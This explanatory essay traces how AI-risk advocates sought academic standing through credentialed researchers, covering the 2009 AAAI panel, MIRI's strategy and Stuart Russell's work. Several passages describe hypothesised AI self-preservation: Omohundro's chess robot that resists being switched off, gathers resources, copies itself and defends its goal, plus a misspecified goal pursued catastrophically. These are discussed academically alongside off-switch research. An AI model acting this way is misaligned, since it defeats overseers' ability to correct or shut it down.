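# Building academic respectability for AI risk through credentialed researchers

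## What was the AI risk argument, and why did AI researchers dismiss it before 2014?

AI risk is the possibility that highly capable artificial intelligence escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. A few mathematicians and computer scientists have raised it since the middle of the twentieth century, but for most of that time philosophers, futurists and science fiction writers discussed it more than AI researchers did. Between about 2014 and 2022, people who took the risk seriously tried to make it respectable by persuading researchers with recognised standing in AI, such as professors, textbook authors, society presidents and laboratory founders, and mostly did not address the general public. This insider strategy led to conferences, an open letter, research grants and a list of principles. It started from a weak position because leading AI researchers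 had already examined the argument together and were mostly unpersuaded.

### A machine that resists correction

In its simplest form, the argument is that a capable system with a badly specified goal will resist correction, because correction would keep it from achieving that goal. Steve Omohundro, a former professor of computer science at the University of Illinois, illustrated this with a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play once someone turns it off, so if its goal is to play good chess, it should try to stay on, as Omohundro put it in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). It would have this reason to stay on even if nobody had programmed it to fear death. By the same reasoning, the robot should gather resources, copy itself and resist any change to its goal, since a robot with a different goal would play less chess.

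*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute lecture from March 2008, spelled out the assumptions. It defined an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal, whether engineers build it from neural networks, theorem provers or something else. If the system can predict the effects of its actions, it can predict that a future version of itself with an altered goal would work against the present one. It therefore has a reason to protect its goal, and it would treat any barrier around itself as another problem to solve. Omohundro allowed a few exceptions, such as a system whose goal refers to the contents of its own memory, but thought them too odd to matter much in practice.

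The amount of harm depends on the AI's goal, and goals are easy to get wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who worked outside universities, gave an example in 2008. Programmers train a neural network to recognise smiling human faces, then build a powerful AI whose goal is to produce whatever the network recognises. If the network also recognises microscopic pictures of smiles, the AI could meet its goal by filling the galaxy with them. The AI would have seemed to work well during development, when it was too weak to do this.

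In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) argued that the risk comes from deploying an optimiser more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, with results that are hard to predict and perhaps impossible to reverse. The argument does not assume that the AI is malicious or conscious. They credited the mathematician Norbert Wiener with clearly stating the problem in 1960.

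I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, added the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often omit that condition, but Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote it in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

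An intelligence explosion matters to the argument because it could leave too little time to correct mistakes. If AI improves slowly, engineers can find a bad goal in a weak system and fix it. If it improves fast enough, the first serious mistake may be in a system that nobody can switch off.

At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues formalised two of these ideas as academic theses, as Sandberg recounts in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). The orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence does not guarantee good behaviour. The instrumental convergence thesis is that dangerous behaviour like the chess robot's is common unless designers prevent it. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, named for an AI far beyond human ability in almost every domain, became a bestseller.

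Of these four authors, only Omohundro had made a career in AI research, working on machine learning and machine vision. Good was known for his work in statistics and early computing, Bostrom was a philosopher, and Yudkowsky had no academic position.

Their organisations were young and small. By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky and two co-founders set up the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed the development of smarter-than-human AI, and only later decided that the goals of such an AI posed a problem. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and it studied large-scale risks and prospects for humanity until it closed in 2024. Huw Price, Jaan Tallinn and Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race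 has a long-term future* describes them as a philosopher, a software engineer and a scientist. *Our history*, by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), dates the institute's founding and its launch event at MIT to May 2014.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), took up the question years before most of its members had any reason to. Its president in 2008, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell, who later argued for taking the concern seriously. Horvitz felt that the society would eventually have to make a statement because technologists were talking so loudly about intelligent machines. "Technologists are replacing religion," he told The New York Times in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart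 Man* (2009), and compared the appeal of their ideas to that of the Rapture.

AAAI lists 25 panel members, including the two chairs. Among them were prominent researchers such as Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz, Thomas Dietterich and Manuela Veloso. The panel's charge covered the loss of human control over computer-based intelligences and cited Good's intelligence explosion by name. The members worked in three subgroups. David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the one on the pace of progress, public concerns and control. Milind Tambe chaired the one on potentially disruptive advances, which in practice meant shorter-term challenges, and David Waltz chaired the one on ethical and legal questions. After several months of discussion by email and telephone, they met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian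 coast. AAAI's photograph of the attendees shows 19 of the 25 members.

The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on how to handle recombinant DNA, and they wanted to invoke the same sense of scientists' responsibility. But *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the interim report by Horvitz and Selman (August 2009), limited the comparison. The biologists had faced a sudden new power and a recent moratorium on experiments, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace its own scientists openly called somewhat disappointing.

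Horvitz and Selman reported that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" (the supposed moment when machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes unpredictable) and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. They grouped the fear of catastrophe with Ray Kurzweil's hopes of technological utopia, as two versions of the same radical outlook, and traced the fear largely to popular novels and films. McAllester's subgroup recommended that scientists tell people and organisations outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, explain why researchers felt comfortable, and turn attention back to AI's benefits and to shorter-term problems that someone could act on.

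According to the same pages, the panelists also thought more research would be valuable on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex computational systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely its different forms were. Advocates of AI risk asked for much the same work a few years later. Wanting this research was consistent with thinking a catastrophe improbable, but it is unclear how confident the panelists could have been about a phenomenon that some of them considered poorly defined.

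The interim report is also weak evidence of what the 25 panel members thought individually. It records no vote or count of opinions and does not explain the rationale that the panel wanted scientists to share with the public. The closest it comes to a reason is the disappointing pace of AI. The scepticism was not unanimous. McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that machines would definitely out-think humans eventually, possibly within a couple of decades, and that the decisive step would be a computer that improves itself repeatedly. Fortnow (2009), in *The Singularity*, reported the conversation and disagreed, arguing that human self-awareness and reasoning go beyond anything a machine can do.

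The panel focused mostly on nearer-term concerns: privacy, legal liability for the decisions of autonomous systems, machines that fake emotion, and criminals using AI to build better malware. Mitchell told The New York Times that the meeting had changed his thinking and made him want to speak out about the vast amounts of personal data that companies and others collect.

Horvitz treated long-term AI risk as a research question without endorsing the fear. In 2014 he launched a hundred-year programme of studies at Stanford. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), its framing document, listed loss of control as one of eighteen topics. He wrote that research might show such outcomes to be infeasible or show how to make them less likely, and that anxieties needed an answer "even if they are unwarranted". Another topic was the danger that premature anxiety would slow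 or stop valuable AI research.

### Whose opinion counted

People who argued for AI risk in these years came to feel that sceptics kept raising the standard for being taken seriously. The blogger Scott Alexander gave the best-known description of this in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015). He wrote that around 2007 the usual response was to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed it. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and assorted philosophers, cosmologists and technology investors said they were worried, the response became that academics and businesspeople might believe such things, but never "real experts in the field". Alexander cited several press articles that made this point, mostly by quoting the same few researchers, among them Ng, who had sat on the AAAI panel, and Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory.

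Alexander answered with a list of ten living researchers, plus Turing and Good. The list disproves the claim that the view had no expert support, but it can't show how common the view was, because Alexander picked people who had said something strong about superhuman AI. Not all of them were warning about it. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, expected intelligent robots to replace humans as our evolutionary heirs and welcomed this.

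The demand for experts was also reasonable. Hawking, an expert on black holes, had no special knowledge of machine learning. A reader who wanted to know whether AI might escape control had good reason to ask people who built it, and in 2009 the panel had given the best available answer from such people. The advocates could fairly complain, though, that the press treated a handful of quotable sceptics as the voice of the whole field.

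### Grounds for doubt

A researcher in 2009 could point to fifty years of AI predictions that had not come true. Sandberg recalls that most mainstream thinkers did not think AI was progressing very fast, and that the Oxford institute was unusual in expecting transformative systems fairly soon. In its early years, the institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and they felt pressure to write about less relevant subjects that other academics would recognise.

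Funders had cut research budgets in the past when AI failed to live up to inflated expectations. "Hype killed AI four times in the last five decades," LeCun wrote in 2013, in a passage that Alexander quotes. Researchers had learned to distrust anyone who exaggerated what AI could do, and even people who warned of machines taking over the world seemed to be doing that. It did not help that the warnings came from an organisation with "Singularity" in its name, a word most people knew from Kurzweil's books.

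Critics also objected to the substance of the argument. In 2006 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied to an early version of the smiling-faces example that it requires an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny drawing from a human face. Yudkowsky answered that the AI might understand perfectly well what its programmers had meant and still act on the goal they had actually written. Adding an instruction to satisfy the programmers would not solve the problem, because the AI could satisfy them by rewiring their brains. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, considered this incoherent because a machine told to check with its programmers before acting would have to ignore that instruction in order to rewire them.

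Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on the narrow point, since knowing what someone wants does not by itself produce a motive to provide it. Loosemore's broader complaint was harder to answer at the time. The scenarios relied on a logic-based machine that maximises an explicit numerical goal, and nobody had built one that came close to general intelligence. He counted "precisely zero" examples, compared with seven billion human minds that appear to work on other principles. Without a system to test, neither side could settle the question by experiment, and many engineers saw no reason to spend time on it.

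Some of the hostility went well beyond these grounds. Omohundro had expected colleagues to agree that the problem was real and start designing around it. Instead, some people in his audiences stood up, red in the face, and shouted that economics does not describe intelligence. Others told him that the reasoning applied only to evolved creatures or only to emotional ones.

By 2015 Alexander thought the remaining dispute was mostly about timing. LeCun considered an AI uprising very unlikely and very far off, but he agreed that people should think about it and design precautions, and said there was quite a bit of time. That judgement depended on the field's slow pace, and the field was already speeding up. Sandberg notes that the advances in machine learning during the 2010s surprised even insiders.

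## Why try to persuade researchers before the public?

By 2013 a few small organisations believed that AI might one day escape human control, but most of the experts they might have cited thought this unlikely. The organisations put much of their effort into persuading those experts, rather than bypassing them to warn the public, because of what AI researchers controlled.

Established researchers sit on hiring committees, review papers and advise on grants. A doctoral student who wants to study how to keep AI under control needs a supervisor who finds the subject sensible, and later a hiring committee that agrees. Researchers would also build any dangerous system, so a safety method would do little good if they ignored it, even if many voters had heard of it. Journalists and officials usually can't check a technical argument themselves, so they tend to ask a professor whether it is serious.

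These are claims about how science and politics work, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Fields that fell out with their neighbours

Some of the evidence on gatekeeping comes from outside AI. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) looks at how young fields grow. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had made AI risk a priority. He chose cases partly because they resembled AI risk as it stood in mid-2016. Two of them had grown very slowly: cryonics, which freezes people in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and molecular nanotechnology, a proposal for tiny machines that build things atom by atom.

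In both cases, advocates courted the popular media before doing much technical work, and were dismissive of the nearest established scientists. Those scientists then shut them out. According to a history by a cryonicist, who may be biased, researchers in low-temperature biology asked colleagues with ties to cryonics to resign from professional societies and changed the bylaws to keep others with such ties from joining.

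Muehlhauser was very uncertain that the quarrels had made much difference. The two fields may instead have stayed small because their central ideas were doubtful. Still, someone worried about AI could understandably take the quarrels as a warning.

His best-researched case also supports the opposite conclusion. From the 1960s, philosophers and theologians took over medical ethics from doctors, who had neglected it, and became known as bioethicists. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools required one, and bioethicists had written the available textbook. Many doctors resented this, but the bioethicists didn't need their approval because courts and government commissions wanted answers to ethical questions that the medical profession wasn't supplying. In 2014, no scandal or court case had created similar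 demand for answers about AI risk, so its advocates had fewer ways to gain influence without AI researchers' approval.

Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment more systematically compared ten academic fields that each aimed to develop a technology, such as fusion power or RNA vaccines. For each field, they recorded whether 29 factors were present in each year. They also judged when, if ever, the field became self-sustaining, meaning it could attract money and people without relying on a small group of backers. Eight of the ten did, and a prestigious advocate did not seem necessary. The two that failed stood out for their lack of prototypes and the pushback they had faced from mainstream scientists.

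This suggests that avoiding insiders' hostility matters more than recruiting a famous insider. But two failures are very few to learn from, and one of them, atomically precise manufacturing, is essentially the same nanotechnology that Muehlhauser studied. The lack of prototypes may explain the failures just as well as the hostility does. AI risk had that problem too, since nobody could point to a machine capable of escaping control.

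### Do journalists and officials defer?

Academic standing does seem to help researchers reach policymakers. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a submission to Britain's 2021 assessment of university research, credits the university's existential risk centre with influencing a European Commission policy paper on AI through two written submissions and long discussions with the Commission's expert group. It also credits the centre with creating a parliamentary group on future generations. But universities write these submissions to show themselves at their best, and officials can invite researchers to speak without deferring to them.

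In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Huw Price (2023) complained of a case where a scientist's credentials did not win deference. The question of human extinction had already reached the White House and Downing Street when the editors of *Nature* dismissed "fearmongering narratives", even though one of the worried scientists was Stuart Russell, a well-established Berkeley professor. Price thought this reckless. He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously.

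Price also conceded that the field had major figures on both sides. An editor can't defer to experts who disagree with each other, so this part of the strategy needs something closer to the agreement that climate scientists reached, not just a few eminent names. Under Price's own rule, a small chance of extinction would deserve attention whether or not most experts believed in it. That would make broad agreement less necessary, but the advocates would also have had less need of credentials.

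### What an endorsement is worth

Someone who can't assess an argument can still learn from who makes it. How much they should learn depends on how much likelier that person is to speak up if the risk is real than if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{speaks up} \mid \text{risk is real})}{P(\text{speaks up} \mid \text{risk is not real})}$$

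Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that the risk is real, or odds of 1 to 19. An AI professor then says it is real, and the listener thinks the professor would be ten times more likely to say so if it were true than if it were not. The odds become 10 to 19, or about 34%. Now suppose the speaker instead habitually raises alarms and is only 1.5 times more likely to raise this one if the risk is real. The odds become 1.5 to 19, or about 7%. It would take six such people, each reaching their view independently, to move the listener as far as the professor did.

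(These numbers are only illustrations. Nobody has measured the ratio for any real person.)

The professor's ratio is higher partly because the professor knows more and partly because the professor has more to lose by speaking. A researcher who warns that the field could end in catastrophe risks annoying colleagues and funders, so probably wouldn't do it lightly. A person who runs an organisation for warning about AI would probably give the warning whether or not the danger was real. That person may be right and have the better arguments, but a listener who can't follow them learns little from hearing the conclusion again.

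The same reasoning limits what a long list of signatures can show. If a second professor independently reaches the same view, with the same ratio of ten, the odds rise to 100 to 19, or about 84%. If the second professor signs only because the first one did, and would have done so whether or not the risk was real, the listener should stay at 34%. The ratio can also fall over time. Once there are grants for people who take AI risk seriously, a researcher risks less by claiming to do so, and the claim is weaker evidence.

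Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 review of whether to fund the area, shows a funder trying to reason this way. The reviewers began by asking why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments. Then some prominent ones signed an open letter that linked to a research agenda mentioning loss of control. The reviewers weren't sure the signatories had meant to endorse that part. If they had, the reviewers saw this as a reason to take the risk more seriously. If they hadn't, this suggested that well-placed people weren't examining the question, which also concerned the reviewers.

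That second inference is weaker than it looks, because careless signing doesn't make the danger any more likely. It may show that nobody is watching for the danger, which is a good reason to fund somebody to do it.

### Ten researchers who wait for each other

Bayes' rule shows why a listener might care what insiders say, but not how to get them to speak up. Some may worry privately and keep quiet because everyone around them is quiet. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a simple model of such situations, with riots as the main example, in which each person acts only after a certain number of others have.

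Ten researchers might all be willing to say that AI risk deserves study, but nine of them only after enough colleagues have said so. Suppose those nine are waiting for 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 colleagues. The tenth speaks without waiting, but nobody follows because everyone else needs at least two people to go first. To an outsider, nine out of ten experts appear to reject the idea.

Now suppose somebody persuades the most reluctant researcher, who was waiting for nine others, to sign a statement. Two people have spoken, which is enough for the pair who needed two. That makes four, so the researchers who needed three and four join, followed by those who needed five and six. Eight have then spoken, which is enough for the last two, who needed seven and eight. Persuading one researcher has raised the total from one to ten.

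In this example, persuading any of the nine silent researchers would have worked as well as persuading the most reluctant one. The model gives a reason to persuade an insider, but no reason to choose a famous one unless colleagues count a famous signature as several ordinary ones. An outsider's warning doesn't start the chain, because each researcher counts only colleagues. It could even make researchers more reluctant if it makes the subject look like one for cranks.

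The result is also fragile, because if the two researchers who needed two colleagues had needed three, the extra signature would have changed nothing. Organisers can't see these thresholds, so they can't know whether one more conversation will start a cascade. They can improve the odds by collecting signatures privately and publishing them together. This creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the others have signed and knows that the others know it too.

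Some evidence on whether AI researchers were in this position comes from Holden Karnofsky's essay *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which explained why Open Philanthropy was making the subject a priority. Open Philanthropy's staff had asked 35 AI researchers for confidential conversations, seeking out sceptics, and had held 25, about three quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior people at private laboratories. Karnofsky reported fewer strong sceptics than expected.

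That fits the idea that researchers sounded more dismissive in public than they were in private. But a few prominent researchers who the staff thought were likely to be sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had not thought much about the question. People may also be polite to a foundation that is planning to give out money.

This model is in tension with the one before it. In the example, eight of the ten researchers spoke because others had. A listener who treated all ten as independent witnesses would become almost certain that the risk was real, based on very little evidence. A cascade can make a subject respectable enough for students to work on while giving outsiders little new evidence about the danger.

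### How much of this was planned?

When Price co-founded the Cambridge centre around 2012, he said he wanted to push concern about AI risk forward in the "respectable scientific community", according to the online encyclopaedia entry *Huw Price*.

MIRI's shift from public outreach to research is better documented but harder to interpret. From 2006 to 2012 it held an annual public conference, the Singularity Summit (Timelines, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). In January 2013 it dropped "Singularity" from its name. That April, MIRI (2013) announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and concentrate on mathematical research. It doubted that more outreach would achieve much, and noted that the groups at Oxford and Cambridge had "elite university prestige that MIRI cannot match".

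Another attraction of mathematics was that a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without believing that it matters to humanity, whereas strategic work on AI risk depends on assumptions that many academics don't share. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, had commented on a draft of one MIRI result within hours.

MIRI's retreat from outreach was partly a considered decision to seek academic respect, but its *2013 in Review* traces the retreat to mid-2012, when another organisation, Singularity University, offered to buy the Summit. MIRI would have kept running the Summit if the sale had fallen through. In a 2013 newsletter, *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser told supporters that the transition had been a goal "for roughly a decade", so MIRI had wanted to do this kind of work long before it had a chance of impressing professors.

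MIRI also kept addressing lay readers. Its talks on controlling superintelligence, to about 40 people at Stanford and 20 at Facebook, had produced no visible benefit. In its review of the year, MIRI saw more promise in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction that teaches careful reasoning. It had distributed more than 2,500 paperback copies of the opening chapters. When Muehlhauser asked new donors and researchers how they had first come across MIRI's circle, the most common answer was this story. MIRI was looking for recruits and had no plan to change public opinion.

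By June 2014 there was an explicit division of labour. In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), Muehlhauser left most outreach to Oxford, Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute and Russell. He put their success down partly to their university affiliations and "impressive advisory boards". He had also heard that AI researchers were starting to ask what they and their students could do. The outreach he was handing over was still *public* outreach, so the plan was partly about which people should do the talking. (MIRI reversed its own part of this in 2024 and turned back to the public.)

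Nate Soares, who took over MIRI from Muehlhauser in June 2015, expected the biggest change under his leadership to be "more engagement with the academic mainstream". He said MIRI's default way of dealing with important AI researchers who disagreed was to publish papers and attend conferences. In the same online question session, he named policy work and international coordination among the most neglected parts of reducing existential risk.

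The Future of Life Institute stated its intention more plainly. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who led it, wrote in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* that the goal of the 2015 Puerto Rico conference was to move the conversation "from worrying to working", as quoted in SuperSummary's study guide to the book. Participants were meant to stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on research projects that could start at once. This makes it easier for researchers to join in, since they can support work on making software reliable without professing a belief in catastrophe.

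Tegmark was writing after the conference had succeeded, so hindsight may have made its purpose seem clearer. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives a similar aim, finding promising research directions, and says the organisers kept the media out so that people could speak candidly. Not everyone who attended expected it to work. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), Soares recalled that he arrived ready to field objections and was surprised by how quickly people agreed.

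Open Philanthropy gave the fullest reasons for caution about publicity. Karnofsky thought raising the profile of AI risk had already contributed to crude media coverage. Such coverage could lead to premature regulation, and researchers who opposed it might become hostile to any discussion of risk. He also wanted top AI researchers to play leading roles in safety research, because research without their support might make people take the whole subject less seriously. Open Philanthropy had co-funded the Future of Life Institute's first grants only because a panel of experts would help choose the recipients.

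In its 2015 review, Open Philanthropy guessed that people would see less need for regulation if computer scientists visibly paid more attention to the risks. For this funder, persuading researchers was at least partly a way to hold off early government action. Other advocates kept quiet because they feared that a popular message would lose its meaning, that talk of powerful AI would tempt people to build it, or that political parties would take sides.

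The Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy planned to persuade researchers first, and both said so at the time. MIRI acted partly from strategy, partly from old ambitions, and partly because it had a convenient offer for its conference. None of these documents records a joint decision to keep the subject from the public. Some of the apparent strategy was probably habit, because Price and Bostrom were professors, and professors take their ideas to other academics first.

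### Decades to spare

This approach assumed that there was time. Open Philanthropy thought in 2015 that the largest risks were "probably still at least couple of decades away", though it also cited a survey in which many researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs within ten years. A year later, Karnofsky saw at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He thought it could also easily be more than a century away. He wanted to use long-term funding to build up a field of research, a process he described as "necessarily slow".

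Persuading researchers first could be slow. The eight successful fields that Snodin and Kinniment studied took between 5 and 63 years to become self-sustaining, with a median of 18. A field that started in 2015 and took 18 years would become self-sustaining in 2033, close to the end of Karnofsky's 20-year period. If transformative AI came early in that period, advocates would have spent most of the available time on researchers, with little left for voters and governments.

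Karnofsky expected that if transformative AI were very close, many people would be "intensely aware" of its benefits and risks and would work to increase the benefits and reduce the risks.

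## How did Stuart Russell and other insiders come to speak for the concern?

A plan to persuade AI researchers needs some of them to speak up first. The most important was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. With Peter Norvig, later head of research at Google, he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. More than 1,300 universities in 118 countries use it, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Stuart Russell*. Critics could dismiss Hawking or Musk as outsiders, but Russell was harder to dismiss because many AI experts had learned the subject from his book.

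### From a textbook to a newspaper

Long before he had an answer, Russell asked what would happen if AI succeeded. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he traces the question to a scene in David Lodge's novel *Small World*, where a young scholar asks a panel of rival literary theorists what follows if everyone agrees with them. The theorists are dismayed because they had thought only about winning. Russell felt that the leaders of AI were in a similar position. The first edition of the AI textbook he co-wrote, published in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which mentioned good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. In a 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, he said that people in AI had not been thinking about this much in those days, probably because success seemed too far away.

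Russell says he changed his mind in 2013, becoming convinced that the issue belonged in mainstream AI and was possibly the most important one facing humanity. That August he raised it with colleagues at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Beijing, where he organised and chaired a panel on what would happen if the field succeeded. The other speakers were Henry Kautz, a recent AAAI president; Sebastian Thrun, who had developed Google's driverless car; Anders Sandberg, from Bostrom's institute at Oxford; and Joanna Bryson, who worked on robot ethics at the University of Bath.

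Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, remembered the discussion as "intense but cordial". It was held in Beijing on a Friday afternoon, after the last research papers, and several panellists had wondered whether the audience would go sightseeing instead. The hall was full, more so than for many of the main lectures. Bryson concluded that AI researchers really cared about the topic, though a full hall doesn't show that they were worried, and Thrun was extremely optimistic. When someone in the audience asked for specific recommendations, Bryson recalled Russell saying that AI researchers should get their act together as scientists working on biological weapons had, and do better than the physicists did.

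Russell gave some of his reasons in his slides, *The Future of AI*. Progress was accelerating, companies and armed forces were racing, and the field might soon have a roadmap. He called success "the biggest event in human history" and added that it was perhaps also the last. In his book, he writes that he first tried out his ideas in public that November, before an audience of mostly retired people at a London art gallery, and he traces the line about the biggest event to that talk. But he had already given the warning in his slides three months earlier, to a hall full of AI researchers, whom he perhaps didn't count as the public.

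In April 2014, Russell, Stephen Hawking and two MIT physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, brought the concern to newspaper readers. They wrote an article tied to the film *Transcendence*, which had just opened and in which anti-AI activists shoot a Berkeley AI professor. The Huffington Post published it on 19 April. In the Independent's version, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, they wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". They complained that little serious research on this took place outside non-profit institutes such as MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and those at Cambridge and Oxford.

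From then on, Russell writes, he was "publicly committed" to the view that his field might endanger his species. But this step was public outreach, and it relied on Hawking's fame. The Independent's headline named Hawking but not Russell, the only one of the four who worked on AI.

### Did someone recruit him?

By the spring of 2014 Russell had joined the network of organisations that the article mentioned. He, Hawking and Tegmark sat on the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), as Moss (2014) noted on the university's philosophy website, and CSER promoted the article as the work of its advisers. Tegmark was bringing in other famous people too. Scientific American reported that Bill Gates, Hawking and Elon Musk had spoken out in response to an initiative of his. A sceptic could suspect that the organisations had deliberately recruited a professor.

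The dates suggest that Russell came to the concern on his own. He published the textbook section five years before Yudkowsky and his co-founders set up MIRI. He organized the Beijing panel himself, and he seems to have joined the Cambridge board only in 2014.

Russell didn't work out the whole argument alone. He credited Omohundro and Bostrom in print with explaining how a capable system with the wrong values could cause disaster, and he told Quanta Magazine that "the community" had gradually refined its case. Most likely he found the question by himself and took much of the answer from outsiders, whose organisations then gave him a larger audience. No one persuades him before 2013 in any of these accounts, but such a conversation could have gone unrecorded.

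### The worry as an optimisation problem

Russell's main contribution to the argument was to restate it in terms that AI researchers already used. He did this in a November 2014 exchange over Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that the fear of an all-powerful AI recreates old religious ideas. Lanier asked readers to imagine cheap drones that kill people. He thought it made no difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm directed them, because the danger comes from the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world. He argued that society should control the actuator.

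In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) agreed that people had made many bad arguments for AI risk, but he defended the argument about badly specified goals and put it in mathematical terms.

If a machine can affect *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a program that plans deliveries to save time, with no penalty for fuel, will burn any amount of fuel to save a second. If people care about one of the missing variables, the result may be terrible, and a better optimiser may produce a worse one.

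Russell was describing a fault that many engineers had seen in their own software, while Omohundro's chess robot and Yudkowsky's smiling faces required them to imagine a machine that nobody could build. Russell also had a partial answer to Lanier, which was that a highly capable system with an internet connection would have plenty of actuators because it could reach billions of screens and most infrastructure. Lanier's advice still works for weaker systems, which people can keep away from dangerous equipment.

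Russell wrote that nobody in the field wanted to regulate basic research, and that the field should replace its goal of pure intelligence with intelligence that is "provably aligned" with human values. He thought AI researchers should treat control as part of their research, as fusion researchers treat containment. He also told Quanta Magazine that alignment mattered commercially, because nobody will buy a household robot after one has cooked the cat because there was no food in the fridge. But he admitted that he didn't know whether values good enough for such a robot would be good enough for a much more intelligent machine.

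### A robot that wants to be corrected

Russell's technical proposal began with inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns the behaviour that maximises a score it is given. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program watches someone and works out what score that person seems to be maximising. Russell's example is a robot that sees its owner crawl out of bed, grind some brown objects in a noisy machine, add hot water and milk, and look happy. The robot should infer that people value coffee in the morning.

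Well before he became known for warning about AI, Russell worked on how a machine could use people's behaviour to infer what score they are trying to maximise. In 2000 he published some of the first algorithms for this with Andrew Ng, who later became one of the best-known sceptics of AI risk. A basic difficulty is that many scores can explain the same behaviour. A score that is always zero would fit any behaviour, because no behaviour could do better than any other. People also make mistakes, so their behaviour is an imperfect guide to what they want.

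Another problem is that a robot which simply copied its owner's preferences would want to drink coffee itself, when a helpful robot should want the owner to have some.

Russell dates his version of this thought to a journey on the Paris Metro, which *AI and Uncertainty* places on a winter evening in 2014. He was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on the way to a choir rehearsal. In *Will AI rule the world?*, de Quetteville quotes Russell's recollection of thinking that the purpose of AI must be to improve human experience, but that AI doesn't know what the quality of human experience is.

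In 2016 Russell and three Berkeley colleagues, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, turned the idea into mathematics. Russell now calls the result an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and both receive the same reward,

$$R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$$

where *s* is the state of the environment, $a_H$ and $a_R$ are the actions of the human and the robot, and $\theta$ stands for the human's preferences. The human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible $\theta$ and revises these as it watches what the human does. Since the robot's reward depends on preferences that it doesn't know, it can often do better by asking a question or accepting a correction.

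The same four researchers applied this to the off switch. Omohundro had argued that a chess robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off. In the researchers' game, a robot considering an action can take it, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, leaving the human free to switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6, and −10 with probability 0.4. If the human knows which it is, the choices have these expected values:

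$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{act} &= 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2 \\
\text{switch off} &= 0 \\
\text{wait} &= 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6
\end{aligned}
$$
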